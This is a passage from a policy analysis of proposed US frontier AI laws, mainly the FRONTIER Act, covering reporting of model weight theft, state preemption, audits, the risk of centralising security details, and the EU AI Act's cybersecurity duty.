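| Measure | Who is covered | What triggers it | Who is told | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | A planned release of a model that passes the NSA's classified threshold | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
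| Great American AI Act draft | Frontier developers above a revenue threshold | A critical safety incident | CAISI, and state attorneys general who ask | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| FRONTIER Act, incident report | All frontier developers | Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration | The under secretary, and state attorneys general who ask | 72 hours |
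| FRONTIER Act, urgent report | All frontier developers | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Law enforcement | 24 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, audit | Large developers | Every year | The public, in a redacted version, and federal and state officials | 30 days after the company gets the auditor's report |

How the government would use a report is less clear. A company would have to give only the date, the reason the event counts as an incident and whether it involved internal use of a model, unless the under secretary required more by regulation. After a theft, the under secretary could order a new assessment of a very large developer, but would have no general power to investigate other developers.

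The bill also does not require the under secretary to pass the report to the FBI or the NSA, which would be best placed to find out who stole the model and to warn other companies. An official would presumably call them anyway, but Congress could require it by adding a sentence to the bill.

### What would happen to state laws

The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The July bill narrowed the override but made it permanent. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting, which explicitly includes theft of model weights. The sponsors meant the override to displace the relevant parts of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

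The July text might still let a state require good security directly. A law that made companies keep their weights on an isolated network seems to fall outside all three areas, because it would not be about disclosure, audits or reports. If so, California could still impose a duty like the one in SB 1047, though companies would certainly contest it.

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that instead uses floor preemption. The bill would override state laws that protect people less than the federal law does and keep those that protect people more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trahan has not published the full text.

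The article raised the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". The comparison is easy for rules on the theft of weights, because requiring a report within 72 hours is plainly stronger than requiring one only after an injury. Comparing entire laws would be harder. California's law protects some whistleblowers, unlike the July bill, but requires fewer reports of theft. If courts compared the two laws as a whole, a state could lose a useful rule because another of its rules was weak. Courts could avoid this by comparing the laws rule by rule.

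### Objections from industry and from critics

Technology companies want a single national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that this figure depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

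This argument is weak for weight security. The three state laws apply mainly to companies with revenue above $500 million, and their security clauses are almost identical, so one description of a company's defences could satisfy all three. It would be stronger if states began to require particular measures, because a company can't easily run the same servers under conflicting rules.

Critics of the bill worry more about losing state laws before the federal system works. Brad Carson, president of ARI, objected that its override of state laws would take effect immediately, while the market for private verifiers would take years to develop, and that the override would never expire. The bill would also give companies a year to publish their frameworks, so for up to a year there might be no enforceable law requiring a developer to describe how it protects its weights.

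A simple fix would be to delay the override until the federal duties begin. After that, a country concerned only with theft would be better off under federal law, because the federal reporting rule is much stronger. That may not be true for the other risks these laws cover.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its override of state laws made it harmful overall. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, called even a three-year override too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them.

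The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended the June draft's division of work, arguing that private verifiers can adapt faster than a federal regulator. It added that state attorneys general would share enforcement, so that the federal government would not be a single point of failure.

### The risk of collecting security details in one place

Like S. 5601, the FRONTIER Act would gather security details that spies would want. A company could remove sensitive details from the documents it publishes, but would then have to send the under secretary a complete copy. One office would therefore hold unredacted accounts of how the leading developers protect their weights, along with reports of past break-ins.

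The bill requires the under secretary to restrict incident reports to staff who need them and to protect the reports from unauthorised access. As written, this rule covers only the reports that companies submit through the incident and risk channels. It does not mention the unredacted frameworks, which companies submit under a different subsection.

Sharing incident reports and the verifiers' assessments with the states adds to the risk. Any state attorney general could request them, so copies might end up in dozens of offices, few of which have experience defending secrets against a foreign state. The sponsors want several enforcers, which conflicts with good security.

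Verifiers would be another target, because they would have continuing access to a very large developer's records, staff and systems. The bill lets companies make the annual auditors work on the premises and bar them from taking notes. Although verifiers would probably see more than the auditors, the bill allows only "reasonable" restrictions on them, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

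These dangers do not outweigh the value of oversight. The documents would contain no model weights, and a thief who had read them would still have to get past the defences. Officials also can't set sensible requirements without knowing what companies do. Inspecting the most sensitive pages in person would reduce the risk, as with S. 5601. After an incident, the states could receive a short notice at first, and the technical details could stay in Washington until a state needed them for a case.

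### Two other approaches and the European duty

Two other bills each cover one of the functions that the FRONTIER Act combines. The AI Incident Reporting Act focuses on notifying the government after an incident. For theft, the most important choice in any such law is whether the loss of model weights counts as an incident before it has harmed anyone. The American AI Security Act would make the NSA's review of models before release mandatory, the kind of preclearance that Trump declined to authorise in his order.

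If review were mandatory, a company could not avoid scrutiny by refusing to volunteer. The NSA also knows more than most agencies about how foreign spies work. But reviewing a model's capabilities does not make its weights harder to copy, and a review just before release comes late, because the weights exist throughout training and a company may use the finished model internally for months. A security duty like the one in SB 1047 would cover that whole period.

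The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, not only to describe their security. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. It applies to American companies that offer such models in Europe, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign the code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. They also promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days. However, the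 Act's term "adequate" is vague, and the code's minimum is closer to SL3 than to the level needed against a foreign intelligence service.

### Where the measures stand after the elections

The order remains in force, but Trump or a later president could revoke it. The Great American AI Act was only a draft. The FRONTIER Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The AI Incident Reporting Act and the American AI Security Act face the same deadline.

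Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that Trahan may reintroduce the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes in the new version. These would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

The change of majority makes a strong bill more likely to pass the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and then Trump's signature. Overriding state laws was probably the main benefit the July bill offered industry and many Republicans. By letting stronger state laws survive, Trahan has made the bill more attractive to its critics on the left but may have made those Republican votes harder to win.

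In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When someone compromises an AI system, its members plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened, and to advise Congress on how to respond. Until a law requires companies to report thefts, the caucus will depend on them to do so voluntarily.
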